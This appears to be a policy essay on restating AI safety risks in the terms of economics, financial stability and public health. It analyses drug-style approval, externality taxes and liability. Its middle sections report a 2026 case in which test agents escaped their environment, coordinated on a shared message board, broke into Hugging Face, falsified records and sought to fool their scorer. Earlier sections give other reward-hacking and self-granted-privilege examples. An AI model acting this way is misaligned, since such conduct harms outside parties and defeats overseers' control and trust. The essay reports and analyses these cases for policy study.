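# Explaining AI safety risks in the language of economics, financial stability and public health

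## The technical claims and the three policy vocabularies

AI safety is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how people can prevent it. Much of the current work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and many of the researchers work for the handful of companies that build them. These researchers have their own terms for what can go wrong. The officials who would have to act on their findings work in finance ministries, central banks, regulators and health agencies, whose statutes and statistics were developed for other problems, such as pollution, bank runs and cholera. So somebody has to restate the technical claims in terms these institutions can act on. That person can misread a claim, or understand it but choose a vocabulary that fits it badly.

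### Five technical terms

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. The term doesn't imply malice, and the examples can be minor. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes a training exercise for an agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks by operating software. The agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp, but the interface offered no way to set one, so the agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and used them to change the time. Researchers also use the term for far more alarming possibilities, up to future systems that work against human interests for years. A minister who hears "misaligned" therefore cannot tell how serious a problem the speaker means.

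One way the gap can open is through reward hacking, where a system scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. Developers train agents partly by trial and error. A program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In another of OpenAI's cases, an agent had to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original. It used a flaw in the set-up to copy the original and submitted the copy. This earned full marks, so training reinforced the copying. OpenAI adds that it is hard to say which shortcuts count as reward hacking, because a clever shortcut is sometimes what the developer wants.

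A claim about dangerous capability concerns what a model could do, regardless of what it tends to do. A dangerous capability is any ability that would let a model, or a person using it, cause serious harm. One example is the ability to find and exploit software security flaws without human help. Developers often switch off a model's safeguards when they test for such a capability, because a refusal would hide it.

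Loss of control means AI systems acting outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily correct or stop. California's attorney general alleges one such case in a lawsuit against OpenAI, though no court has yet tested the allegation. According to the complaint, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, an agent got out of its test environment on 20 September 2026, OpenAI detected this within minutes, and the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

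Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may change how it behaves. For instance, a model might follow its instructions whenever a task looks like a test but depart from them in ordinary use. Its test results would then be poor evidence of how it behaves once people rely on it.

### Three receiving vocabularies

For an economist, a harmful activity becomes a public problem when the people who decide on it do not bear its full cost. If a factory pollutes a river that other people drink from, the harm to them is an externality, a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it. Economists treat safety as a matter of degree, because some precautions cost less than the harm they prevent and others cost more. A treasury economist will therefore ask how much expected harm, in money, one more unit of the activity adds, who pays for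 it, and what it would cost to avoid. Most of the policy tools change the firm's incentives. Governments can tax the activity, make the firm liable for damage, require it to insure, or set a standard where prices would not reduce the harm enough.

Central banks and other financial-stability authorities start from the observation that every bank may look sound by itself while the system is close to failure, because banks lend to one another, hold the same assets and depend on the same suppliers. In finance, systemic risk is the risk that a whole system fails through such linked or shared weaknesses (EU AI law defines the term differently). Supervisors call a rule macroprudential if it concerns the stability of the whole system and microprudential if it concerns the soundness of one firm. The law obliges banks to report to supervisors regularly, so supervisors are used to having a great deal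 of confidential data, which they use to map who is exposed to whom. They can order firms to hold larger capital buffers, run stress tests against imagined crises, and supervise more closely the firms whose failure would do the most damage.

A health agency treats harm in a population as the problem, and it can begin work before anyone knows the cause. Its basic activity is surveillance, which means continuously collecting and interpreting data on that harm. The agency needs a definition of a case, so that two hospitals count the same thing. It also needs to know how many people were at risk, since forty cases in a village and forty in a country call for different responses. It can then compare places and months and notice changes. Its powers include requiring doctors to report cases, investigating outbreaks, isolating the sick, vaccinating people, and withdrawing contaminated products.

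### What a frame does in government

Each of these vocabularies can serve as a frame, meaning that it presents a problem as one of a familiar kind and so suggests who should act and how. In government, the question of who should act tends to come first. If a minister calls a harm pollution, it goes to the environment ministry, whereas calling the same harm an outbreak sends it to a health agency with different staff, powers and budget. This can happen without anyone having decided which agency is best suited to handle it.

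The choice of policy instruments depends on which institution takes up the problem. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, which collects 55 analogies for AI, traces the effects of framing through the whole life of a policy, from the research that attracts support to the way judges read a statute. In one of its examples, treating AI systems as products makes product-safety law appear to fit. Legislators can extend that law easily, but it may fail to cover risks that arise while a company is still developing the system. A loose phrase such as "ethical AI" also allows groups with quite different aims to support the same programme.

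The choice of vocabulary also determines who must prove what. A medicines regulator makes the manufacturer show that a drug is safe and effective before anyone may buy it. A person who sues over a polluted well must usually show the damage and its source. A bank supervisor can demand more capital based on a hypothetical crisis. Evidence about frontier models is thin in many areas, and the lack of evidence disadvantages a different party under each of these arrangements. An AI company would have good reason to prefer the rule used in the pollution lawsuit, because the person claiming harm has to prove it.

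Wording has a limited effect, though. The same review cites a 2011 experiment in which participants read about crime described as either a beast or a virus. The "virus" readers gave more weight to public-health-style remedies, but most of them still favoured law-and-order responses, though by a smaller majority than the "beast" readers. The effect may well be larger for an official than for study participants giving opinions, because the category a problem falls into can decide whether she has any legal power over it.

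### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face is an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into it during a test unrelated to the platform.

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) for the dangerous capability described above. In each task, an agent receives software with a known flaw and has to turn that flaw into a working break-in. It proves success by retrieving a "flag", an otherwise meaningless string of data. The instructions allowed the agents to use only the specified flaw. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks with some safeguards off. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

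Many of the tasks, 30 to 40 per cent according to the benchmark's creators, had no solution. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents later discussed among themselves. Agents with impossible tasks started to look for a way round them. Some noticed that all the agents used the same internal store of software packages, and on 8 July they began to leave each other messages there.

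The fullest account of what came next is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the records. They count roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent took part. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. A product-safety law could miss such a model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use.

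Hugging Face bore most of the harm outside OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, written before the company knew whose agents they were, reported unauthorised access to internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, and it advised users to change their access tokens. According to OpenAI, the agents also downloaded four private code repositories. IBTimes UK reports that Hugging Face later concluded the only customer content they had reached was five datasets apparently linked to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. The agents also misused an account at a company that OpenAI does not name, took over an application run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems.

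Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several signals that OpenAI missed or did not act on. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents using the package store as a message board during an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In early July the agents' activity brought the store down, and OpenAI replaced it, fixed the weakness it had found and resumed testing within days. The next alarm came on 19 July, eleven days after agents had reached the public internet and six days after Hugging Face had locked them out. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and blocked the evaluation the same day.

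This sequence matters in deciding whether to call the episode a loss of control. The agents got past barriers meant to hold them, and for more than a week nobody at OpenAI knew that they had attacked another company. Once responders understood what was happening, they could shut the test down. The record therefore gives good support for saying that people did not notice in time, but not for saying that they could not stop it.

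The investigators disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI says that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", which makes the intrusion a plain case of reward hacking. Fortune (2026) had given much the same account in July, and Hugging Face's own investigators thought that the agents were after reference solutions. METR concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would check their records and disqualify any flag obtained by the wrong route, so they wanted to find out how to deceive it. OpenAI had never turned on such a check, and the agents could simply have submitted their flags.

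"Wanted" and "inferred" are shorthand here for what METR found in the agents' chains of thought, the text a model produces as it works. That text is better evidence than a guess from outside, but METR lists serious weaknesses in how it read the text. There were about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, so the investigators had much of the material read by agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators could not rule out that these agents had misled them. Around 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified, though every case METR found was a small trial. OpenAI chose the period under study and could remove non-public information from the text.

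METR's version still seems more likely. Many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible, so searching for stolen solutions would have been of little use to them. Hugging Face also seems to have become less sure of the other version. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that an edit to the public account replaced firm language about answer keys with a statement about apparent connections. Both motives may well have been present among the some 700 agents.

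The accounts agree on other points. The agents wanted a passing score. Their chains of thought show that they recognised the attack as outside their assignment, and METR says they joined because they expected it to help the group find a way to cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". When they tried to falsify records, their target was the automatic scorer; METR saw no reasoning about deceiving humans, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to do so. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that he saw "no malicious intent", but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* makes clear that he was speaking of OpenAI the company. A restatement for policymakers should separate the firm's intentions from its agents' behaviour, since a court may well ask about the firm's intentions.

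How far the incident generalises is still in dispute. OpenAI calls it an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents, and reports that its production safeguards would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. California presents the break-in as part of a pattern in its complaint, and says that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents while telling investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean 80 successful attacks. METR cannot settle the matter, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded both the question of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Delangue puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at "close to zero". Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) rightly describes that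 as a personal judgement, and adds that studying failures like this one does not yield a rate for future catastrophes. For the same reason, the incident does not prove that catastrophe is near.

The people closest to these events have already framed them in several ways. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the intrusion "primarily as a security issue" and only later as the work of misaligned models. This change shifts attention from the security of the test environment to how the company trains its models. California has sued for public nuisance and unfair competition, so the state must prove its case before a judge, and the remedies are an injunction, an order to abate the nuisance and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026)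 proposes framing the events as an epidemic among agents, but acknowledges that the reported incidents do not establish the full causal chain.

An official could begin a minister's briefing in any of three ways. In an economist's terms, OpenAI ran a test for its own purposes, and part of the cost fell on Hugging Face and its users, who had no say in how carefully OpenAI ran it. In a central banker's terms, one shared service linked thousands of test runs that OpenAI had treated as separate, so a weakness in one place involved hundreds of agents and then affected another company. In a health officer's terms, some 1,200 agents were in contact through a message board, and about 700 of them took up a harmful behaviour within days. OpenAI's surveillance detected this six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

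## Choosing a frame and testing the analogy

Any of those three briefings could give a minister an accurate picture of July 2026 and still lead her to the wrong remedy, because each opening suggests a policy instrument that worked on a different problem. Whether that instrument will work on AI depends on what the two problems have in common, though many of the similarities and differences people argue about don't matter.

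### How an analogy carries an argument

In 1983, the psychologist Dedre Gentner set out an influential account of analogy called structure mapping. It holds that an analogy carries over relations between things and drops most features of the things themselves. In one of her examples, comparing an atom to the solar system means that a heavy body attracts lighter ones and that this attraction makes them revolve around it, not that the nucleus is yellow or hot. People also prefer relations that belong to a connected system, usually a causal one. They leave out the relation "the sun is hotter than its planets" because it doesn't help explain the orbits.

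The same holds for policy comparisons. Someone who likens an AI risk to pollution is claiming that a firm decides how much of a harmful activity to carry on, that other people bear part of the cost, and that the firm therefore does too much of it. A critic could refute this argument by showing that developers already pay for all the damage, but not by pointing out that software emits no smoke, because the argument doesn't depend on physical similarity.

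In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher Mary Hesse divided analogies into three parts, using the theory that treats gas molecules as billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of the properties known to be shared, such as motion and collision. The negative analogy consists of the known differences, such as colour, which balls have and molecules do not. The neutral analogy consists of the properties that nobody has checked yet. Hesse thought this part the most productive, since it gives scientists properties to test next. Physicists learn something even when a neutral property turns out not to carry over. In policy, the neutral analogy is the dangerous part, because a legislature may take such a property for granted and build an agency on it before anyone finds that it does not carry over.

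### A procedure for testing the comparison

The first step is to write out the technical claim as actor, mechanism, condition and evidence. "AI agents can escape human control" has a vague actor and no mechanism, condition or evidence. A usable claim about the July events would be that several hundred of one developer's test agents (actor) coordinated through a shared software store and broke into another company (mechanism) while many of their tasks had no solution and some safeguards were off (condition), according to records that the developer and outside investigators read (evidence). An official needs the condition to judge how widely the claim applies, because without it a finding about one unusual test becomes a claim about all agents.

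The next step is to choose a frame by asking about the harm. If it falls on people who had no part in the decision, the language of economics applies. If it depends on parts that many organisations share, or on links between them, financial stability is the closer match. If it recurs across a population or passes from one case to the next, public health fits, because a health agency will know what to count. The July incident meets all three conditions, so the questions do little to narrow the choice there. They are more useful for ruling frames out. When a chatbot gives one customer bad advice about a product and the harm goes no further, all three frames are probably a poor fit and ordinary consumer law will do.

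The next step is to list the relations on which the proposed instrument depends, because a frame can be apt even when some of those relations don't hold. A tax works only if somebody can measure the taxed amount and the payer can reduce it. Isolation works only if officials can find a case before it causes others. The analyst then marks each relation as holding, failing or unknown. The unknowns need their own category because supporters will tend to treat them as holding and opponents as failing.

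The last step is to ask whether the instrument would still work where the analogy fails. Every comparison has some disanalogies, which are relations that hold in the familiar case but not in the new one. A disanalogy matters if the instrument depended on the missing relation and nothing else can do the same job. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* adds two easy checks, which are to ask what other comparisons would fit the same features and which features this one hides.

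### "An AI model is like a new drug"

The comparison behind calls for an "FDA for AI" is a good test case because scholars have examined it closely. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines and high-risk medical devices. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call its main instrument approval regulation, in which the regulator makes a firm test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may move to the next stage. The claim that might justify this for AI is that a developer (actor) releases a model whose abilities nobody fully knows (mechanism) to millions of people who will use it in ways the developer did not foresee (condition), and that tests before release cover only some of those uses (evidence).

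A drug trial supports a decision about later use only if the trial and that use are related in certain ways. How well the analogy holds on these points depends on whether it is applied to a frontier model or to a product built on one for a single purpose, such as software that sorts patients by urgency.

| What a premarket trial relies on | Single-purpose application | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
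| Fixed product: people later use the same thing that the firm tested | Holds while the version stays the same | Fails |
| Defined use: the trial covers the purpose for which people will use it | Holds | Fails |
| Measurable endpoint: experts agree which outcomes to count | Holds for some uses | Unknown |
| Representative sample: results in the trial predict results in use | Can hold | Fails |

A drug sold in a pharmacy is the same molecule that was tested in the trial, so the FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients. Companies that build on an AI model, however, can change what it does by training it further on their own examples or connecting it to software that gives it new tools. A regulator could require new approval after each change, but it would first have to decide which changes count. The FDA has faced a milder form of this problem with medical devices, some of which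 it allows onto the market because they resemble approved ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) cites reviews that found successive generations of devices had drifted from the use the FDA originally approved.

The FDA judges a product against its maker's claims, and a frontier model comes with no short list of claims. Yet the Ada Lovelace Institute points out that regulators can approve even software with a wide range of medical purposes, because experts agree on where its dangers arise and how they reach patients. There is no such agreement about frontier models, and this is a stronger objection to the FDA analogy than the models' generality.

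An endpoint is the outcome a trial measures to judge a treatment, such as survival or tumour size. Carpenter and Ezell observe that in medicine the list of things that could go wrong is usually manageable. Researchers know to look for liver damage, for example, and have statistics on how often it occurs and what follows from it. Testers of frontier models can measure some dangerous capabilities, and the July test was an attempt to measure one, but they don't know what else could go wrong. They also tend to look for what they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell recall that supervisors ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices. Reward hacking can also make the measures AI testers do have unreliable. The benefits of AI are hard to measure too. A drug regulator has to weigh efficacy against harm, but the AI Now Institute's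 *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds no consensus on what efficacy means for AI.

A sample lets a regulator turn a count of harms into a rate. Suppose that none of *n* patients suffers a given harm, and that the patients are independent of one another and typical of future ones. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no case would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*, so 3,000 patients without a case suggest a rate below one in 1,000. The same arithmetic applies to 3,000 clean runs of a model, but the assumptions behind it do not hold. Testers cannot sample the requests that users, attackers and other programs will send next year, and more runs of the same kind would not correct for evaluation awareness. The runs may not be independent either, since the July agents left each other messages, whereas one patient's liver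 damage does not spread to other patients. A rate that would be excellent for a medicine may also be poor for software in mass use, because one harmful action per million runs amounts to 1,000 per billion.

Approval at the point of sale also assumes that the main danger begins there. Carpenter and Ezell see little risk that somebody will seize and use a failed drug candidate. An unreleased AI model, however, can be stolen, and it can do harm while its developer is still testing it. An approval requirement at market entry would not have covered the research model behind most of the July agents. To be useful, the requirement would have to apply earlier, perhaps at the start of a large training run, which the Ada Lovelace Institute wants developers to report to regulators in advance.

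### What monitoring after release can repair

Defenders of the comparison can reply that drug regulation continues after the trial. The FDA collects reports of adverse events, can require further studies and can take a product off the market. For AI, such monitoring would address two of the failures fairly well, because it covers uses that nobody foresaw and actual users rather than a sample that testers chose. In one respect, faults are easier to correct in AI than in drugs. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that a developer that keeps a model on its own computers and sells access to it can usually correct a fault itself. A drug company cannot alter pills it has already sold. The institute also proposes that developers report near misses as well as harm, and that they release models in stages, starting with vetted researchers, much as a clinical trial starts with a limited number of patients.

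Monitoring after release closes only part of the gap. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall every copy. Somebody also has to decide what counts as an event, so the endpoint problem applies here too. Monitoring relies on harm that has already happened, which may be tolerable for a rash but not for a catastrophe. Even in medicine, the follow-up is weaker than the comparison suggests. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. The AI Now Institute likewise finds that the agency's ability to act drops significantly once a product is on sale.

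The two institutes disagree about where to place an approval gate for AI. The AI Now Institute thinks the approach transfers best to finished applications, where safety and effectiveness can be checked, and suggests that financial regulation may be a better model for the layer underneath. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants one gate for the underlying model, since a fault there can reach every product built on it, and another for critical uses. Both have a point, because risk spreads from the underlying model but is easiest to measure in the application. The Ada Lovelace Institute partly concedes the measurement problem, since it would begin with light approval requirements and strong disclosure rules, then tighten the requirements as regulators learn.

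Drug-style approval therefore fails the test as a way to certify that a frontier model is safe, but certification is only one of its effects. In Gentner's terms, the causal core of the system is that firms produce evidence because they cannot sell without it. That relation doesn't require the product to stay fixed, as a drug molecule does. The AI Now Institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation?* credits the FDA with expanding public understanding of how drugs work by making companies do the research. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies behave well in front of the regulator because their future profits depend on its next decision. This probably applies to AI developers too, since they keep releasing new models.

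Even this reduced version needs things that drug regulators already have. AI companies do not need equivalent approval before selling their products, so a legislature would have to create that requirement. The regulator would also need to know that a firm was training a model, which Carpenter and Ezell think heavy use of computing power might reveal. Developers could still move to countries with laxer rules. A multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, and requirements that expensive favour large firms. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the conditions for approval regulation may not exist yet, but they do not rule out governments creating them. For a minister, "AI needs an FDA" would become something like "approval could make developers show their evidence, but it could not yet certify a frontier model as safe".

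### How analogies act on policy

The drug comparison is one of many. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* lists 55, covering what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an evolutionary process), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what they use it for (a weapon, a judge) and what side effects it has (a pollutant). Its author, Matthijs Maas, argues that such comparisons have effects at five successive stages.

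Even before there is any policy, analogies affect what engineers build and what investors fund. In the early 2000s, on one account that Maas cites, the phrase "computer on wheels" helped to keep engineers working on electric cars during a slump. Analogies also draw particular disciplines to a subject. For example, the similarity between software code and legal text attracted legal scholars. They also help to set the agenda. Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines gained support by emphasizing the injuries, an approach that has worked less well against autonomous weapons.

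Once officials take up an issue, the comparison suggests which policies to consider. Comparing data to oil suggests that it belongs to whoever extracts it, while comparing it to labour suggests that the people who generate it have a claim to it. In the last stage, the comparison can shape legislation and court cases. In lawsuits over image generators, the plaintiffs called the systems collage tools that store compressed copies of existing pictures. Others answered that a model is more like an inspector who takes every possible measurement of a work of art, in which case copyright law might not apply to the training.

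A poor comparison may do its most lasting damage at this stage, because the wording of a statute can outlive the reasoning behind it. Maas cites American export controls in the 1990s, which set thresholds for "high-performance computers" as if the technology were far more static than it was. Comparisons can also crowd out alternatives earlier on. The European Parliament's *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* (2021) criticises metaphors such as the AI "race" for emphasising competition at the expense of cooperation.

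All of this evidence comes from case histories, most of which allow other explanations. Engineers, for example, could have stayed with electric cars for many reasons. An experiment can isolate a metaphor's effect by changing only the metaphor.

### Do metaphors change policy preferences?

Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky (2011) ran the "beast" and "virus" experiment that Maas cites. In its first version, several hundred students read the same crime statistics for a fictional city, with crime described as either a beast or a virus. About three-quarters of the "beast" readers proposed stronger enforcement, compared with a little over half of the "virus" readers, a gap of roughly 18 percentage points. Yet most participants said the statistics had guided their answer.

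Gerard Steen and colleagues tried to replicate the effect in four experiments in 2014. They removed other figurative phrases that might have reinforced the metaphor and added a version of the report without it. In two of the experiments, they also asked people for their preferences before they read the report. They found no effect of the metaphor, but reading about crime made people keener on enforcement whichever version they saw. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public attitudes to the answer options had shifted since their first study, and they reported the effect again in new experiments. A single word may well matter under some conditions, but an 18-point effect is not dependable.

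Such results are also hard to apply to AI policy. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, warns that researchers use "frame" in several conflicting senses and can therefore credit frames with effects that the underlying theory does not support. He proposes a common list of 49 frames, derived from a database of 685 metaphors and 82 earlier studies. The list could make future experiments easier to compare, but it doesn't show whether any of the frames changes a reader's mind. An experiment on one word in a crime report is also weak evidence of how readers would respond to a briefing that presents a whole problem as an externality or an outbreak.

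A large study of AI metaphors by Cheng and colleagues, published in January 2026, is relevant to the question but doesn't answer it. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* reports that the researchers collected more than 12,000 metaphors from a nationally representative American sample over twelve months. People's metaphors became warmer and more human-like over that time, but implied less competence. The warmth and competence in a person's metaphor also predicted trust in AI and willingness to use it, after allowing for demographic differences. The blog takes this as evidence that metaphors could be used to manipulate trust, but the data don't support that conclusion because the researchers asked people for their own metaphors instead of assigning them at random. People who already trusted AI may have chosen friendlier ones. Testing the effect on policy would require describing the same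 incident to officials as an external cost, a systemic risk or an outbreak, assigned at random, and recording which powers they chose to use.

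## Restating AI risk as a cost to third parties

Calling the July break-in an external cost means that OpenAI chose the precautions and Hugging Face bore part of the damage. An economist would expect that arrangement alone to lead to too little care, whoever was involved. This reasoning goes back to Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), and most proposals to tax AI developers, sue them or require them to carry insurance start from it.

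### The Pigouvian rule

A firm that carries on an amount *q* of some activity earns a profit of π(*q*) and imposes an expected harm of *H*(*q*) on outsiders, which is the externality. Left alone, the firm expands until one more unit adds nothing to its profit, so π′(*q*) = 0. Society does best where profit minus expected harm is largest, which is where π′(*q*) = *H*′(*q*). The firm goes past that level because another unit would still add to its profit. The Pigouvian rule is to charge the firm, for each unit, the expected harm to outsiders from one more unit at the best level, *H*′(*q*), so that stopping there is the firm's most profitable choice.

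If a firm spends *x* on safeguards and is left with a chance *p*(*x*) of an accident that costs outsiders *L*, the best level of spending for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces expected harm by one dollar. A charge of *p*(*x*)*L* gives the firm a reason to spend this much, but only because the charge falls as the firm becomes safer. A flat tax on computing power would lead developers to use less of it but wouldn't reward safeguards, since a developer with excellent safeguards would pay the same rate as one with none.

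The rule leaves some harm in place, and that remainder is all a treasury economist means by an "optimal" level of harm.

### Misalignment inside the firm, harm outside it

Misalignment more closely resembles what economists call a principal-agent problem and isn't itself an externality, though a briefing can easily confuse the two. In a principal-agent problem, one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who may want different things and whom the principal cannot fully observe. A contract helps, but no contract covers every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, treats the reward that an AI system receives in training as a contract with gaps. A robot that earns points only for carrying boxes across a room has no reason to steer round a vase in its way. A human worker would steer round it because custom and law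 fill the gaps in her contract.

Economists also have a result that resembles reward hacking. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that an employer who pays generously for the measurable part of a job can expect workers to neglect the rest. The July scorer likewise checked the flag but not how an agent had obtained it. The policy implications differ, however, because an employee wants a wage and fears dismissal, and her employer can use both to influence her. A developer produces an agent's tendencies through training and may not know what they are, so a fine or dismissal aimed at the agent has no known motive to act on.

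Many failures of this kind hurt the developer. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer may leave, so the developer has good reason to fix the fault even without a tax. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that insurers can improve safety much less where a product harms its own buyers, broadly because the market already punishes the seller. People outside the transaction can't punish the seller this way, because they have no business to take elsewhere.

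A model can also harm third parties without being misaligned. A model that writes convincing letters for a fraudster does what its user intends. In July, both problems occurred together. The principal-agent account helps explain why the agents broke in, and the externality account helps explain why OpenAI may have had too little reason to prevent it.

### A hypothetical release

Suppose a developer can earn $10 billion by releasing a model that has a 1 per cent chance of doing $5 trillion of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is $50 billion. But a court can take no more than the firm's assets, which are worth $800 billion, so the firm's expected liability is at most 1 per cent of that, or $8 billion. The firm therefore expects to gain at least $2 billion and releases the model.

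Now suppose a safeguard costing 5 billion would halve the risk. It would reduce the expected harm to society by 25 billion but the firm's expected liability by only 4 billion, so the firm does not buy it.

| Choice | Expected result for the firm (billion dollars) | Expected result for society (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Release without the safeguard | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 50 = −40 |
| Release with the safeguard | 10 − 5 − 4 = 1 | 10 − 5 − 25 = −20 |
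| No release | 0 | 0 |

Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof because its assets are too small to pay for the harm it could cause. Even with 800 billion dollars at stake, this firm counts only 16 cents of each dollar of harm from a 5 trillion dollar catastrophe. It would need about 1 trillion dollars at stake before the release became unprofitable.

A fully liable firm would cancel this release rather than buy the safeguard, because even the safer version loses 20 billion. If the release earned 40 billion instead, the firm would buy the safeguard and go ahead, with an expected gain of 10 billion. The judgment-proof firm would still skip the safeguard.

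Competition makes caution more expensive for a firm. Suppose that installing the safeguard takes three months, and that the delay gives a rival a 30 per cent chance of capturing the market. The delay then costs the firm up to 3 billion dollars in expected revenue, on top of the 5 billion. Society loses much less, because customers can buy a similar product from the rival, which receives the revenue instead. If a safeguard is only just worth buying, this extra cost could deter even a firm that had to pay for all the harm it caused.

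*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which developers might all prefer to slow down together, but none can trust the others to do it. Friedman adds that rivals can copy a good safety tool once it is released, so the firm that paid for the research gets only part of the benefit. Trout argues that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. A charge on harm doesn't fully correct the copying problem, because the inventor still can't collect from the firms that use its tool. Subsidies or prizes for safety research address that problem better. These are all arguments from incentives, and Friedman doesn't measure how much safety spending competition displaces.

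### Testing, release and the trouble with taxes

The hypothetical firm knows that its risk is 1 per cent, but real developers don't know their own risk and often disagree with regulators about it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), presents a theoretical model based on that disagreement.

The model has two periods, one developer and *N* identical households. In the first period the developer can sell its algorithm to everyone or run a beta test by selling it only to a limited group. In the second period it can sell to everyone or withdraw the algorithm, depending on what the test revealed. Each user harms every household by an unknown amount. The most that a user will pay is *v*, and the expected harm that one user does to each household is *h*. The developer may suffer too, and its exposure, χ, is 0 if it escapes the harm and 1 if it suffers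 as much as one household.

Without regulation, the developer sells to everyone at once if *v* ≥ χ*h*. Society would want that only if *v* ≥ (*N* + χ)*h*. With 1,000 households, a price of 10 and χ = 1, the developer sells to everyone at once if *h* is at most 10, but the highest *h* at which society would want this is just under 0.01.

When *h* is above the limit, a test can still be worthwhile. The chance that a test on μ users yields information is (μ/κ)^α, where κ is the number needed for certainty and α is less than 1. If κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5, then 100 testers give a 10 per cent chance of learning something and 2,500 give a 50 per cent chance. Each additional tester adds less information than the one before, but every tester adds harm. The best test size depends on the ratio of the expected gain from deciding later with better information to the net cost of one more tester now. The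 developer sees a higher ratio than society does, because it ignores most of the harm and is more optimistic, so it tests on too many people. At α = 0.5, doubling the ratio quadruples the test size, up to κ. Guerreiro and colleagues regard Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Claude Mythos that Anthropic announced in April 2026, as a real case of such testing.

A Pigouvian tax on realised harm would correct these problems if the developer and society held the same beliefs. The developer in the model can charge users everything the algorithm is worth to them, so once it also pays for the harm, its profit moves one for one with society's gain. But a developer that is more optimistic than society about safety expects to pay less tax than society expects it to. If it is certain that its algorithm is safe, it expects to pay nothing and always releases it.

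The alternative is to charge for expected harm in advance, using the regulator's estimate. This works better, but an optimistic developer still underestimates its own exposure and overestimates the value of a large test, so the right tax depends on what the developer believes. Pessimists would owe less, so every developer would have a reason to claim to be pessimistic.

Taxes fail only in some cases. In the second period, a regulator that knows nothing of the developer's beliefs can still get the right decision by setting the tax at zero for a good algorithm and at the full price for a bad one. But a single tax rate cannot give every kind of developer the right size of test. This problem applies only to taxes proportional to sales. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues describe a tax that works perfectly by confiscating the revenue of any developer that departs from the right number of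 users, though in practice it would be a legal limit with a fine attached.

They also examine limited liability by capping each period's tax at that period's revenue. The tax on realised harm then fails even if everyone agrees about the risk. The charge on expected harm still leads to the right decision about final release, because the cap matters only for algorithms that should stay off the market anyway. Tests remain too large, however. The hypothetical firm, for example, could never pay 5 trillion dollars after a catastrophe, but it could pay 50 billion beforehand and would not release if it faced that charge.

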